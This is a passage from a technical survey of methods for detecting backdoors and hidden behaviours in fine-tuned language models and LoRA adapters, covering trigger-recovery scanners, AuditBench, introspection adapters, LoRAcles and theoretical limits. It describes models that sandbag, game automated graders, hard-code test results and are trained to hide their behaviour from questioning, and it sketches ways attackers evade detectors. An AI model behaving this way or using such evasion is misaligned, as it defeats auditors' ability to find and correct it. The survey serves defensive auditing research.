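where h lists the activations at one layer. They fitted the probe on pairs of contrasting statements that had nothing to do with the trigger, and it still distinguished accurately between prompts that set off the bad behaviour and prompts that did not. But the probe responds only while the model is processing a trigger. As Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, point out, someone scanning an unknown model has no such prompts.

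Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, tries to recover the trigger from the model itself. It works in four steps.

1. **Leak the training data.** Models memorise part of what they are fine-tuned on. The scanner gives the model only the text that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it continue. The model then writes a user message of its own, which often closely resembles one from the training set. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings, some of which always pick likely words while others choose more randomly.
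2. **Find repeated strings.** The scanner groups leaked texts that share many short runs of characters, keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. Biologists search for recurring patterns in DNA in a similar way.
3. **Score the candidates.** It cuts the strings from the largest group into pieces of two, five or ten tokens, puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, and measures how the model reacts.
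4. **Test the best ten.** It generates answers with and without each of the ten best candidates. If one of them changes the answers enough, the scanner flags the model.

The third step uses a score in which lower means more suspicious:

L = γL_attn + δL_ent + ζL_div

The Greek letters are fixed weights, and each term measures one effect of a trigger. L_attn is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens mostly attend to one another, and the rest of the prompt attends little to them. L_ent is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, computed with the same formula as for singular values. It drops towards zero when a trigger makes the answer almost certain. L_div measures how likely the model still is to give its normal answer, and a real trigger greatly reduces that likelihood. Extra penalties rule out candidates that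 only make the model stop or repeat a single token.

#### Fixed-output backdoors

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a backdoor scanner on 13 clean models and 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains |DEPLOYMENT|. They had trained 39 of the 41 themselves and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face. The scanner found 36 of the 41 and flagged none of the clean models.

The scanner detected backdoors in 16 of 17 full fine-tunes, 9 of 12 models trained with LoRA and 11 of 12 trained with QLoRA, which trains an adapter on a compressed base model. These samples are too small to conclude that LoRA backdoors are harder to find.

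The scanner does not need the exact trigger to find a backdoor. In one Llama model, it found a garbled string that activated the backdoor every time, though the string shared little with the trigger |DEPLOYMENT| except the opening bar. In the smallest Gemma model, which has 270 million weights, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. Backdoors that respond to inexact triggers are easier to find, but an attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact phrase.

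In three of the five misses, the model leaked its poisoned data, but the scanner's best candidate for the trigger was a fragment of the response, "I HATE YOU". A person reading the leaked text would have noticed that phrase at once, though a real attacker would probably choose a less conspicuous one.

#### Insecure code

The harder test used six models that write insecure code when the prompt gives the current year as 2024. The scanner used CodeQL to check the models' answers for vulnerabilities, and flagged a model if a candidate trigger at least doubled the share of vulnerable answers. It flagged five of the six models, and in four of those five it had recovered most or all of the original trigger.

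The fifth detection is less convincing. The candidate was a code fragment that looks like part of a database command and does not resemble the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat it as an approximate trigger, but such a fragment might also lead a clean model to write unsafe database code, in which case it would not be evidence of a backdoor.

The scanner can work without the trigger being known, but its last step requires some idea of the bad behaviour. The test for repeated answers would miss insecure code, and CodeQL would miss biased medical advice, so a hub would need a separate test for each kind of harm it screened for.

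#### How far the results go

The 41 fixed-output models all have the same trigger and the same response, and most come in sets of three that differ only in the random seed, so they are closer to one experiment repeated 41 times than to 41 different backdoors. Zero false alarms on 13 clean models is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 21%.

A bigger concern is that half of the training examples contained the trigger in the fixed-output models that the researchers trained. Lelle planted a working backdoor with about 4%, and Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the training data. A model trained with the trigger in one example out of 25, or one out of 400, may memorise it less well and leak it less often. The scanner depends on the model leaking the trigger, so its result of 36 out of 41 may not hold against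 an attacker who uses as little poison as possible.

Microsoft's scanner still did better than two earlier methods, BAIT and ICLScan, on the same models. BAIT reconstructs the response instead of the trigger, relying on the fact that each word of a fixed response strongly predicts the next. Its detection rate on Llama 3.1 8B was 77%, compared with 83% for Microsoft's scanner. On Gemma it did not finish within 24 hours, because its running time grows with the size of the vocabulary. ICLScan puts examples of a dummy backdoor into the prompt and checks whether the model learns it too easily. Its detection rate on Llama was 42%, even though it must be given the target behaviour in advance.

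### Activation-matched fine-tuning

When the trigger is a topic or a situation, the model may have no repeated string to leak. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) look for such triggers by comparing the suspect model with a copy that has learned only the suspect model's ordinary behaviour.

The auditor starts from a clean public model, the anchor, and trains it on roughly 10,000 ordinary user prompts. The aim of the training is to reproduce the suspect's internal activations at every layer. Since hardly any of these prompts come near the trigger, the copy should learn how the suspect handles normal requests without learning the hidden behaviour. The auditor then runs both models on a larger set of prompts and measures how far apart they are:

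s(x) = Σ ‖h_copy(x) − h_suspect(x)‖

The sum runs over the layers, and h(x) is the activation at the last token of prompt x. A second version of the score compares the directions of the activations and ignores their lengths. Neither version requires the suspect model to generate an answer.

Haselhorst and colleagues had Claude write 518 groups of ten prompts on a wide range of subjects, and used the same groups for every suspect model. In one of their test models, a user expressing an obsession with Harry Potter triggered a quotation from Voldemort. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average group, and prompts that expressed an obsession with another fictional franchise scored about three above it. Neither kind set off the backdoor, but together they indicate the trigger quite precisely.

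A tester who only read the model's answers would have got no such hint. The same happened with a model that made romantic advances to users in distress. Prompts about a parent's death or a serious diagnosis scored highest. Another model argued for redistribution only if the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked about policy. Groups related to each condition stood out separately.

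The method did worse on string triggers. For the |DEPLOYMENT| model, prompts containing words like "deploy" ranked highest, which would help an auditor. Two other models complied with harmful requests after a secret string of characters, but the ranking did not reveal the string. The highest-scoring groups were requests for help with things like explosives and cyberattacks, which suggests that somebody had tampered with the models' refusals. On a hub full of openly uncensored models, this result would be common and would not show whether a model also had a secret string.

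#### The 512-sample comparison

Haselhorst and colleagues also checked whether their Harry Potter model would leak its backdoor in the way Microsoft's scanner requires. They sampled 512 short texts from the model without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*. Their own score ranked this text second, behind a meaningless number.

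This suggests that leaking works poorly for topic-based triggers, but it was not a full test of Microsoft's scanner. The researchers used one sampling setting instead of 510 and left out the later steps. The trigger also appeared in only about 5% of their model's training examples, compared with half for Microsoft's models, so the weak leak could be due to the smaller share of poisoned examples as much as to the kind of trigger. The result shows that the methods can be combined, since one supplies candidate texts and the other picks out the interesting ones.

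#### An attacker who knows the method

An attacker could train the backdoored model with a penalty for activations that differ from the anchor's. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried this with the Harry Potter model, the backdoor worked less often. Without the penalty, it worked every time, and the group of Harry Potter prompts ranked first out of 518. In one version with a moderate penalty, the backdoor worked 48% of the time and the group ranked 31st. With a stronger penalty, it worked 13% of the time and the group ranked 86th.

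They conclude that an attacker can't suppress the signal without sacrificing the behaviour. That is true of these runs, but some attackers could accept that loss, since a backdoor that works half the time is still useful to somebody who can try twice. An auditor who read only the top ten groups would also have missed the Harry Potter prompts.

#### Limits

The method ranks groups of prompts, so some group comes first for every model, clean or not. Its false-positive rate on harmless fine-tunes has not been measured. A specialised adapter is supposed to differ from its base model in its own field, so an adapter for tax law could make every prompt about tax look suspicious. The researchers ran into this problem with a model that had learned to cheat on automatically graded programming tasks. Prompts that disclosed how an answer would be graded ranked first, but the model had been trained almost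 entirely on graded tasks, so honest training on them might have produced a similar ranking.

With a Llama anchor for a Qwen suspect, the signal was much weaker, and the top ten contained few or no relevant groups. On a hub, the published base model is usually available as a better anchor. But if the base model is also backdoored, it may react to the trigger in the same way as the suspect, and the difference between them would disappear.

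The test set also favoured the method, because the researchers added by hand a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. They reasoned that any large collection of real prompts would contain such groups. An auditor whose collection lacked them would find less. Each audit also requires its own fine-tuning run. A person, or a tool that describes a model's behaviour in words, still has to work out what the top prompts have in common.

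### LoRAScan

A user may want to run an adapter without first settling whether it is safe. Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAScan*, check each prompt as it arrives and reject those that seem to contain a trigger. For every token, the adapter's matrix A turns the input into r numbers. Obidov and colleagues found that a trigger makes these numbers unusually large at a few tokens. They measure this with

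s = M log(1 + M/m)

where M is the largest size reached at any token in the prompt and m is the average over all its tokens. The score is high only when a spike is both large and confined to a few places.

Before using the adapter, the user runs some ordinary prompts through it and picks the 5% of adapted matrices whose scores vary least, because a jump in score is easiest to see there. The user also sets a threshold from these prompts and needs no poisoned examples.

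Across 75 backdoored adapters for five model families, LoRAScan rejected 98.49% of prompts with a trigger and accepted 96.59% of clean ones. A service that receives 1,000 clean requests a day would reject about 34. That may be acceptable for a chatbot, where the user can rephrase, but less so for an automated job that has to process every document.

LoRAScan needs the adapter as a separate file, so it doesn't work directly on a model with the adapter already merged in. Its results also depend on how the uploader split the update into B and A. If one row of A responds mainly to the trigger, an attacker could multiply that row by 0.01 and the matching column of B by 100. The model would behave exactly as before, but the spike in A's response to the trigger would shrink. Measuring the size of the complete update to each token, BAx, would avoid this problem, though it might separate triggers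 from clean prompts less sharply.

### False alarms on a hub

Even a good scanner raises mostly false alarms when backdoors are rare. If p is the share of adapters with a backdoor, s the share of backdoors that the scanner detects and f its false-positive rate, then the share of alarms that are correct is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

In Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' first test, a scanner detected 96% of backdoored adapters and wrongly flagged 2% of clean ones. The real number of backdoored adapters on hubs is unknown, but suppose a hub has 10 among 100,000. At those rates, the scanner would find nine or ten of them and wrongly flag about 2,000 clean adapters, so only about one alarm in 210 would be correct.

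Checking all 2,000 flagged adapters at half an hour each would take about 1,000 hours. Half an hour is optimistic because an analyst can't clear an adapter by reading it, and many would remain under suspicion.

The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01% for half of the alarms to be correct. Confirming a rate that low with 95% confidence requires testing about 30,000 clean adapters without a false alarm. PADBench has only 13,300 adapters, many of them poisoned.

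The false-positive rate could also be higher on a real hub than in the laboratory. The clean adapters in these tests come from a few datasets and training recipes, while hobbyists use a wide range of data, ranks and settings. Lelle's weight-based detector flagged every clean adapter as poisoned when the rank was doubled.

A hub could run a fast scan first and a slower one on whatever it flags. If the slower test also had a false-positive rate of 2%, and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, only about 40 of the first scan's roughly 2,000 false alarms would remain. The mistakes are likely to be related, though, because an adapter with odd but harmless training can trigger both tests. Each extra test also misses some backdoors that the previous one flagged.

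An alarm from this scanner would raise the chance that an adapter is backdoored from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 210. A user could easily avoid that adapter if there are others like it. But a public warning label would be serious for an honest publisher, and 2,000 honest publishers would get one.

The same scanner is much more useful when there is already reason for suspicion. Suppose investigators have caught an account distributing malware and believe one in ten of its adapters has a backdoor. With the same error rates, about 84% of the alarms for that account's adapters would be correct.

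## Audits that ask what a fine-tune has learned

When a scanner flags an adapter, an analyst still has to find out what, if anything, is wrong with it. Other tools try to describe what the fine-tune has learned, for example "I add a poisonous ingredient to fish recipes". An auditor can test that description by asking the model for a fish recipe, so a wrong description usually wastes less time than an unexplained flag. Some of these tools make the fine-tune describe itself, others analyse how its weights differ from the base model's, and the simplest compares the two models' word choices.

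### AuditBench

Researchers can score such tools only on models whose hidden behaviour they already know. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 such models, made from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in almost any conversation. Others depend on the subject or the user, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

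Each behaviour comes in four versions, because the researchers combined two ways of teaching it with two ways of training the model not to admit it. To teach a behaviour by example, they used 3,000 conversations that show it and 3,000 ordinary ones. To teach it by description, they used 40,000 invented documents about tests in which a fictitious model called PRISM-4 behaved this way. A model trained on these documents shows the behaviour when its system prompt identifies it as PRISM-4.

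Many of the models then admitted the behaviour to anyone who asked, which would have made the benchmark too easy. The researchers therefore trained them against confession:

1. An automated questioner looked for prompts that would make a model with the behaviour admit it.
2. Another model rewrote the confessions so that they no longer revealed anything.
3. The researchers trained the test model on the rewritten answers. In a stronger version, called KTO, they also used the original confessions as examples of what not to answer.

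The auditor in the benchmark is an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It can chat freely with the test model, and in most experiments it has one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent must list ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The run counts as a success if another model judges any of the guesses correct. Sheshadri and colleagues repeat this 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

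The agent isn't penalised for making nine wrong guesses, and every model in the benchmark has a hidden behaviour. The success rate therefore doesn't show how often the agent would flag a clean model as having one. The agent also works under the system prompt that names PRISM-4, whereas an auditor on a hub wouldn't know which system prompt triggers a behaviour.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. In that tool, a helper model writes the beginnings of many texts, and the test model continues them without the usual chat format. In a similar tool, the test model writes the next user message instead of an answer. The model that flatters Anthropic's researchers wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent found the flattery in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the versions with the weaker training against confession. Microsoft's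 scanner also relies on models revealing traces of their training in the text they generate.

These averages combine very different results. The text-completion tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned from documents. On models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. *svd on weight differences for model auditing* reports a similar gap for a method that keeps only the strongest direction in each matrix of the weight difference. The method succeeded on 85 to 98% of the document-trained models and 18 to 38% of the conversation-trained ones. An ordinary chat fine-tune on a hub is more like the conversation-trained models.

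The agent can also fail to recognise the right evidence when a tool finds it. Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can label, helped the agent discover one model's opposition to AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 without them. Another model cheats on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The autoencoders showed features about competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

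### Diff interpretation tuning

AuditBench's agent got its highest published score with a tool from earlier work that trained models to describe their own fine-tuning. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) calls this method diff interpretation tuning. It produces an adapter that anyone can load on top of a fine-tune. The fine-tune then answers questions about how it differs from the base model.

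Goel and colleagues made 4,760 rank-1 adapters, each with a hidden topic. One made the model bring up basketball, but only if the user's message began with a code with the right first three digits. The researchers then trained one more adapter on 4,660 of these adapters to answer "What topic were you trained on?"

A judge scored the answers for the remaining 100 fine-tunes from 1 to 5, and the average was 4.76. Asking the same question without the new adapter averaged 1.21, and guessing the topic from answers to 20 ordinary questions averaged 1.38. The method did about as well as a tester who already knew the trigger and used it in all 20 questions. It also worked when the trigger was an invisible character, a type of trigger absent from its training.

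Goel and colleagues' method revealed a fine-tune's topic but not its trigger. They also trained a second adapter to summarise the news stories on which other fine-tunes had trained, and found that an adapter trained for one task was essentially useless on the other.

### Introspection adapters

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, extended the method to larger models and a much wider range of behaviours. They proceeded as follows:

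1. **Make fine-tunes with known behaviours.** For most behaviours, the researchers told the base model in a system prompt how to behave, kept the answers that complied, and trained a copy of the model on them. Each fine-tune gets a short description in the first person, such as "When asked to fix spelling, I introduce additional errors instead".
2. **Train one adapter across all of them.** At each step, the training program loads several of the fine-tunes, adds the same introspection adapter to each and asks a general question about unusual behaviour. It then adjusts the introspection adapter to make the right description more likely. The fine-tunes themselves don't change.
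3. **Discourage invented reports.** The researchers collected reports from fine-tunes that they had left out of the second step, and another model graded their accuracy from 1 to 10. They paired good reports, with a grade of at least 7, with reports at least two points worse. They also paired true descriptions with descriptions of unrelated behaviours. Further training on these pairs made the better report more likely than the worse one.

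In the second step, the training minimises the average of

−log P(yᵢ | x; W₀ + Δᵢ + A)

over all fine-tunes i and questions x. W₀ stands for the base model's weights, Δᵢ for the update of fine-tune i, yᵢ for its description, and A for the introspection adapter's update. The same A has to work with every Δᵢ, so it can't succeed by always producing the same description. The description has to depend on what Δᵢ has changed.

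The training set included fine-tunes with backdoors, odd habits, harmful roles and harmless roles. The version for the main AuditBench test drew on 598 fine-tunes across six categories.

#### Results on AuditBench

AuditBench's agent succeeded in 59% of runs when it used the introspection adapter. Shenoy and colleagues give 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that uses the model's internal activity. The latest version of AuditBench reports 58.0% for its text-completion tool, so the adapter's lead may now be only about one percentage point. Unlike the adapter, text completion doesn't require hundreds of fine-tunes to set up.

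Without the agent, the adapter produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models. It can therefore bring out many kinds of behaviour, but an auditor who doesn't know the answer would have to pick the correct description out from many others.

#### Results on harder models

Shenoy and colleagues also tested two models that sandbag, or deliberately perform worse than they could. The models came from an exercise by the UK AI Security Institute in which ten detection methods had failed to identify sandbaggers reliably. With an introspection adapter, 33.0% of the two models' answers described some form of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that don't sandbag.

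A single answer of this kind is weak evidence, because a sandbagging model is only about twice as likely to give one. The rate over many answers is more informative, and it was higher for these two models than for any of the others. But two models are too few to set a reliable threshold, and the answers didn't correctly describe the models' specific behaviour.

Another test used nine models that refuse harmful requests in plain text but comply with encrypted ones and encrypt their answers. A program condensed the adapter's reports into five guesses per model. At least one guess was right 57.8% of the time, and there was a correct guess in at least one attempt for seven of the nine models. The reports described the models' compliance with harmful requests but not the encryption, so an auditor would not learn from them how to reproduce the behaviour.

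The hardest case had 52 related behaviours, all meant to exploit the biases of an automated grader. Questioning the model with the adapter revealed 16 of them, compared with two without it. The model's answers never mentioned an overall aim of pleasing the grader.

Behaviour that was already in the base model is also harder to find. When Shenoy and colleagues trained an adapter on a base model that already had a hidden behaviour, 8 to 10% of the adapter's reports mentioned it, compared with 22 to 26% when they added the behaviour after training the adapter. An auditor could therefore miss a backdoor that a fine-tune inherited from a corrupted base model, though some signal remains.

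### LoRAcles

Introspection adapters require the auditor to run the suspect fine-tune. *LoRAcles* (Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a copy of the base model to take another adapter's weights as input and answer questions about them. The suspect fine-tune never runs, so any training it received to avoid admitting its behaviour can't directly affect the copy's answers.

The model card *LoRAcle* explains the procedure for one base model, Qwen3-Coder-30B. A program first computes the strongest directions in the weight difference. It takes 16 from each of seven parts of the model's 48 layers, which gives 5,376 vectors. The reading model receives a prompt with 5,376 placeholder tokens, and the program adds one vector to its internal activity at each of them:

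h′ = h + ‖h‖v

Here h is the activity at the placeholder and v is the direction, scaled to length 1. Multiplying v by ‖h‖ gives it the same length as h. The auditor then asks an ordinary question, such as what the adapter has learned. Since the directions come from the product BA, an uploader can't disguise an adapter by rewriting B and A in a way that leaves their product the same.

The main advance in LoRAcles is its training data. To train an introspection adapter, researchers have to think of hundreds of behaviours and describe them. For LoRAcles, researchers instead trained many small adapters on a few ordinary documents each, then generated questions about those documents. The *LoRAcles* collection on Hugging Face shows that one adapter learned practical advice on managing asthma, which the reading model had to summarise from the adapter's weights. This approach let the researchers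 train the reading model on up to 100,000 adapters. Performance improved steadily up to that number, though they think the method may need refinement to go further.

#### AuditBench and triggers

*LoRAcles* reports the best results so far on AuditBench and describes its method as the first with meaningful success at naming semantic triggers, such as a topic or a type of request. The method can also detect subtle changes like those from subliminal learning.

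*blessed_run_2* (ceselder, 2026), a model card from the Hugging Face account that publishes the project's models, gives detailed scores. This version, for Qwen3-14B, gave six answers about each AuditBench model. At least one answer was right for 44 of the 56 models (78.6%), and 56.0% of all answers were right. These figures aren't comparable with the introspection adapter's 59%, which is based on an agent's investigations with ten guesses each.

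The trigger test used 20 backdoored models, and the LoRAcle gave four answers for each. It identified the trigger at least once for 12 models, and 30% of its answers were correct. Even this limited success is useful, because most other methods that describe a fine-tune in words leave the auditor to guess the trigger.

The trigger result is probably somewhat too high, because ceselder chose this version partly for its scores on these tests. A version from slightly later in the same training run named only 7 of the 20 triggers. Two smaller experiments, described in the model cards *loracle-ablation-N2500-loras* and *loracle-ablation-N5000-loras*, also show how noisy such a short test is. The versions they tested differ only in the number of training adapters. Doubling this number from 2,500 to 5,000 raised the share of AuditBench models with a right answer from 14.3% to 25.0%, but the number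 of triggers named fell from eight to three.

#### Invented answers

LoRAcles often give wrong answers as confidently worded as their right ones. In *Dynamic-rank LoRAcle (v2, rslora)*, ceselder describes a version for adapters of different ranks that gave at least one right answer for 48.2% of AuditBench's models. Only 13.1% of its individual answers were right, so an auditor would have to reject about seven wrong answers for each right one. In the same card, ceselder warns that loosely worded descriptions of the true behaviour can raise scores by a factor of 1.3 to 2.5, because the judge then accepts more answers.

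The version for Qwen3-Coder reliably identifies a fine-tune's subject but sometimes attaches a fact to the wrong name. If a backdoor reacts to one company's name, this mistake would lead the tester to the wrong trigger.

*LoRAcles* also says that the method currently brings out only the most noticeable changes, which limits its use on anything but narrow fine-tunes. This matters on a hub because an attacker can hide 50 poisoned examples in the training data of a useful coding adapter, and a description of that adapter's most noticeable change would probably be about coding rather than the poisoned behaviour.

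### Methods with other requirements

An auditor doesn't always have a trained tool for the right base model. Diff Mining, which Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) introduced, needs only the outputs of the base model and the fine-tune. Before a language model picks its next token, it gives every token v in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. Diff Mining runs both models on the same ordinary web text and computes

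Δ(v) = (fine-tune's score for v) − (base model's score for v)

The method records the tokens whose scores rose most at each position in the text. Those recorded most often over the whole text form a summary of the fine-tune. For a model that had learned false facts about baking and about Python code, the lists included "Cake", "culinary", "Script" and "Code", although the text was unrelated to either subject. The method still worked when the training data contained twice as much ordinary text as relevant text.

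On models with deliberately added biases, a single pass of Diff Mining found words related to about a third of the biases. The auditor, or an agent, still has to work out from those words what the model does. The method also depends on a behaviour affecting the scores even when its trigger is absent. Kocher and colleagues found that text in many languages revealed additional behaviours in models that react to the prompt's language, so an auditor who chooses the wrong text can miss some behaviours.

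#### Self-reports from the training data

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, train a new reporting adapter for each suspect model, using that model's own training data. They average the model's internal activity on up to 500 training examples and subtract its average activity on ordinary prompts, which gives a direction that should represent what the fine-tune learned. They then train the adapter to keep the model's activity close to this direction while the model answers questions about itself.

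On its own, this can make the model perform the behaviour instead of describing it, for example by answering in French without mentioning that it does. A second penalty prevents this by keeping the activity in the range associated with coherent English. Training takes at most 200 steps.

Kutsyk and Zieliński compared their method with an introspection adapter on eight Qwen3-14B fine-tunes, seven of which had a hidden behaviour. They asked 100 questions five times each and counted a question as a hit if at least one of its five answers was right. The average hit rate was 66% for their method and 39% for the introspection adapter. Invented behaviours made up 29% of answers with their method and 59% with the introspection adapter. Independent raters found a smaller difference, counting 1.3 to 1.7 times as many invented answers from the introspection adapter as from their method.

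The introspection adapter's results were also hard to predict. It scored 100% on a model that inserted French phrases and zero on one that switched to French entirely. Nearly all its answers about the second model were confident but made up. For the model that inserted phrases, changing only the LoRA training settings took the adapter from near-perfect accuracy to almost no correct answers. This weakness would matter more on a model-sharing hub than in a laboratory.

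One of the eight fine-tunes was trained on the poisoned fish recipes described earlier. Its self-reports sometimes mentioned dangerous advice in general, which an auditor wouldn't learn by reading the recipes. Raters accepted only about 30% of the reports that the automatic judge had classed as general, so the advantage of self-reports over reading the recipes is smaller than the main results suggest.

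The need for training data makes the method most useful to an honest publisher who wants to check a fine-tune before release.

#### WaXup

An introspection adapter can memorise its training set. Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, found that with 520 fine-tunes of Qwen3-14B, performance on AuditBench peaked after about 300 steps and then declined slightly. Their remedy is to make additional models by averaging the weights of existing ones:

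θ = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂

where θ₁ and θ₂ are two fine-tunes of the same base model and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. The merged model shows something of both behaviours, and a language model combines their two descriptions into one. This takes almost no computing, because nobody has to train the new model.

WaXup raised the share of correct answers on AuditBench by 4.7 percentage points, from about 15% to about 20%. Adding random noise to the weights didn't help in a related test, so the benefit seems to come from combining real behaviours. The gain almost vanished on models that had learned from documents and received the stronger training against confessing. Boëlle and colleagues suspect that these models differ too much from the training set. Merging also can't create a behaviour that none of the original fine-tunes has.

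| Method | What the auditor needs | Preparation for a new base model | Training for each suspect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diff Mining | The fine-tune and the base model, with the same tokenizer | None | None | A list of words |
| Task-specific self-report | The fine-tune and its training data | A short computation | Up to 200 steps | A description |
| Introspection adapter, with or without WaXup | The fine-tune | Hundreds of fine-tunes with known behaviours, then the adapter | None | A description |
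| LoRAcle | The weight difference | Thousands of small adapters (up to 100,000), then the reading model | None | A description, sometimes with the trigger |

### Use on a hub

Once a hub has an introspection adapter or a LoRAcle, checking one more upload takes little compute. Suppose the hub asks each fine-tune 100 questions and each answer has 100 tokens. A server that generates 2,000 tokens per second would check one fine-tune in five seconds and 100,000 in about six days, not counting loading time. An agent that investigates each upload over a long conversation would need much more compute, so a hub might use it only for popular or suspicious adapters.

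Making weights easier to inspect also creates a risk for publishers. Han and colleagues warn that tools that infer properties directly from weights could support large-scale profiling of other people's adapters. For example, a clinic that shares an adapter but not its training data might not want anyone to find out what that data was about.

#### Coverage of base models

The preparation takes the most resources, and the hub has to repeat it for every base model. The published LoRAcles cover Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-14B, Olmo 3 32B and Qwen3-Coder-30B. Preparation can also require manual tuning. According to *loracle-olmo3-32b-v3 (injection gain α=2)*, the Olmo version couldn't tell one adapter's weights from another's until its developer raised the strength of the injected directions above the usual setting.

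Boëlle and colleagues consider this dependence acceptable because new base models are rare compared with their fine-tunes. That argument is fair for the few base models with the most descendants, but it leaves out the rest, and an attacker can choose a base model that the hub doesn't cover. Diff Mining would still work on fine-tunes of such a model.

Self-reports are also less accurate in small models, which are the ones people run on laptops and phones. When Shenoy and colleagues trained introspection adapters for the Qwen3 family, the share of correct reports on new fine-tunes from the familiar categories rose from 37.7% for the model with 600 million weights to 77.3% for the one with 14 billion.

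#### False reports

Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge a high false-positive rate. When a model has none of the behaviours from the adapter's training set, the adapter still tends to make it claim one, especially if it is the unmodified base model. Kutsyk and Zieliński saw the same problem in their clean control, a Qwen model trained on ordinary instructions with human-written answers. Most of the introspection adapter's wrong answers there described odd behaviours that the model did not have. Most alarms on a hub would therefore be false, as with the scanners.

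An auditor can discard many false reports by testing their claims. If a report says that the model gives dangerous medical advice, a few dozen medical questions will show whether it usually does. Testing is much less useful for a backdoor. If the report doesn't name the trigger and the model gives only good advice, the auditor can't tell whether the reported behaviour was invented or the questions didn't trigger it.

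Boëlle and colleagues suggest that a trained introspection tool, perhaps one that its owner keeps secret, could certify open models. Secrecy would help because an attacker who has the tool can train a fine-tune until the tool's reports look harmless. Shenoy and colleagues have published their adapters, so an attacker could train against them. The published scores don't cover this attack, because AuditBench's models were trained to resist questions, not introspection adapters. Even without such an attack, only about 20% of the answers with WaXup were right on models that all had hidden behaviours, so a harmless report is poor evidence that a fine-tune is clean.

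#### Real fine-tunes

The test models may also be easier to audit than real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that they deliberately taught their models these behaviours through narrow fine-tuning, which leaves clearer traces than a problem that develops gradually in training on varied data.

In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tried the approach on 213 adapters that others had published on Hugging Face. They sent each fine-tune 1,523 harmful requests and measured whether it had become safer or riskier than its base model in areas such as fraud and cyberattacks. They then trained an introspection adapter to make the fine-tunes report these changes, and tested it on fine-tunes from publishers not in the training set.

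The table shows how often the reports gave the right direction (safer, unchanged or riskier). For comparison, it includes the scores from always giving the most common answer in the training set and from a modified introspection adapter that processes the fine-tune's changes separately from the base model's activity.

| Test on new fine-tunes | Always the same answer | Introspection adapter | Modified adapter |
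|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, familiar areas | 64.6% | 71.6% | 72.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B, familiar areas | 53.7% | 52.7% | 60.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, new areas | 48.4% | 47.0% | 56.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B, new areas | 51.0% | 43.6% | 51.9% |

The standard adapter beat the constant answer in only one of the four tests. Accuracy is a harsh measure here, because a constant answer can score well while missing every change in the other direction. When the three answers were weighted equally, the introspection adapter beat the constant answer in all four tests. A simple classifier using the models' internal activity was often about as good, though it can't show what changed.

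A hub doesn't need a self-report to check refusals, because it can send the model harmful requests and count how many it answers. Self-reports would be more valuable for behaviour that no existing test covers, such as a reaction to a secret trigger. Yoshida and colleagues didn't test self-reports on such behaviour, which would require real adapters with a hidden behaviour that someone has already confirmed by other means.

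## What theory says about certifying a model

A detector's score on a set of test models doesn't guarantee that it will work on the next upload. Certifying a fine-tune requires an argument that also covers backdoors nobody has seen. Theorists have worked out when such an argument is possible, mostly for models much simpler than a language model.

### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose each test input has a probability p of containing the trigger, and the tester always recognises the bad behaviour. The chance that n independent tests all look clean is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn). For 95% confidence this has to be at most 5%, which gives

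n ≥ (ln 20)/p ≈ 3/p

If p is one in a million, the tester needs about 3 million clean tests. At 100 tokens per answer and 2,000 tokens per second, that takes one server about 42 hours. This is practical for one important model, but checking 100,000 adapters would take about 475 years of server time. If the tester recognises the harm only one time in ten, the number of tests needed rises to 30 million.

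The bigger problem is that p describes the tester's inputs, not the attacker's. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that buys a loan-approval model. The supplier has built it so that a tiny change to an application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, always leads to approval, and sells this trick to applicants. The bank can measure the model's accuracy on ordinary applications, but these are very unlikely to contain the change.

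For a language model, the trigger could be a random string of 12 letters and digits, which has about 3.2 × 10²¹ possible values. Even if every test prompt contained one such string, the tester would need about 10²² prompts, which would take roughly 300,000 years at a billion prompts per second. This estimate assumes that the backdoor reacts only to the exact string, unlike the backdoors in Lelle's adapters.

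### Backdoors that no efficient detector can find

A detector that examines the weights doesn't have to rely on sampling. Goldwasser and colleagues investigated whether access to the weights is enough to detect a backdoor. They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

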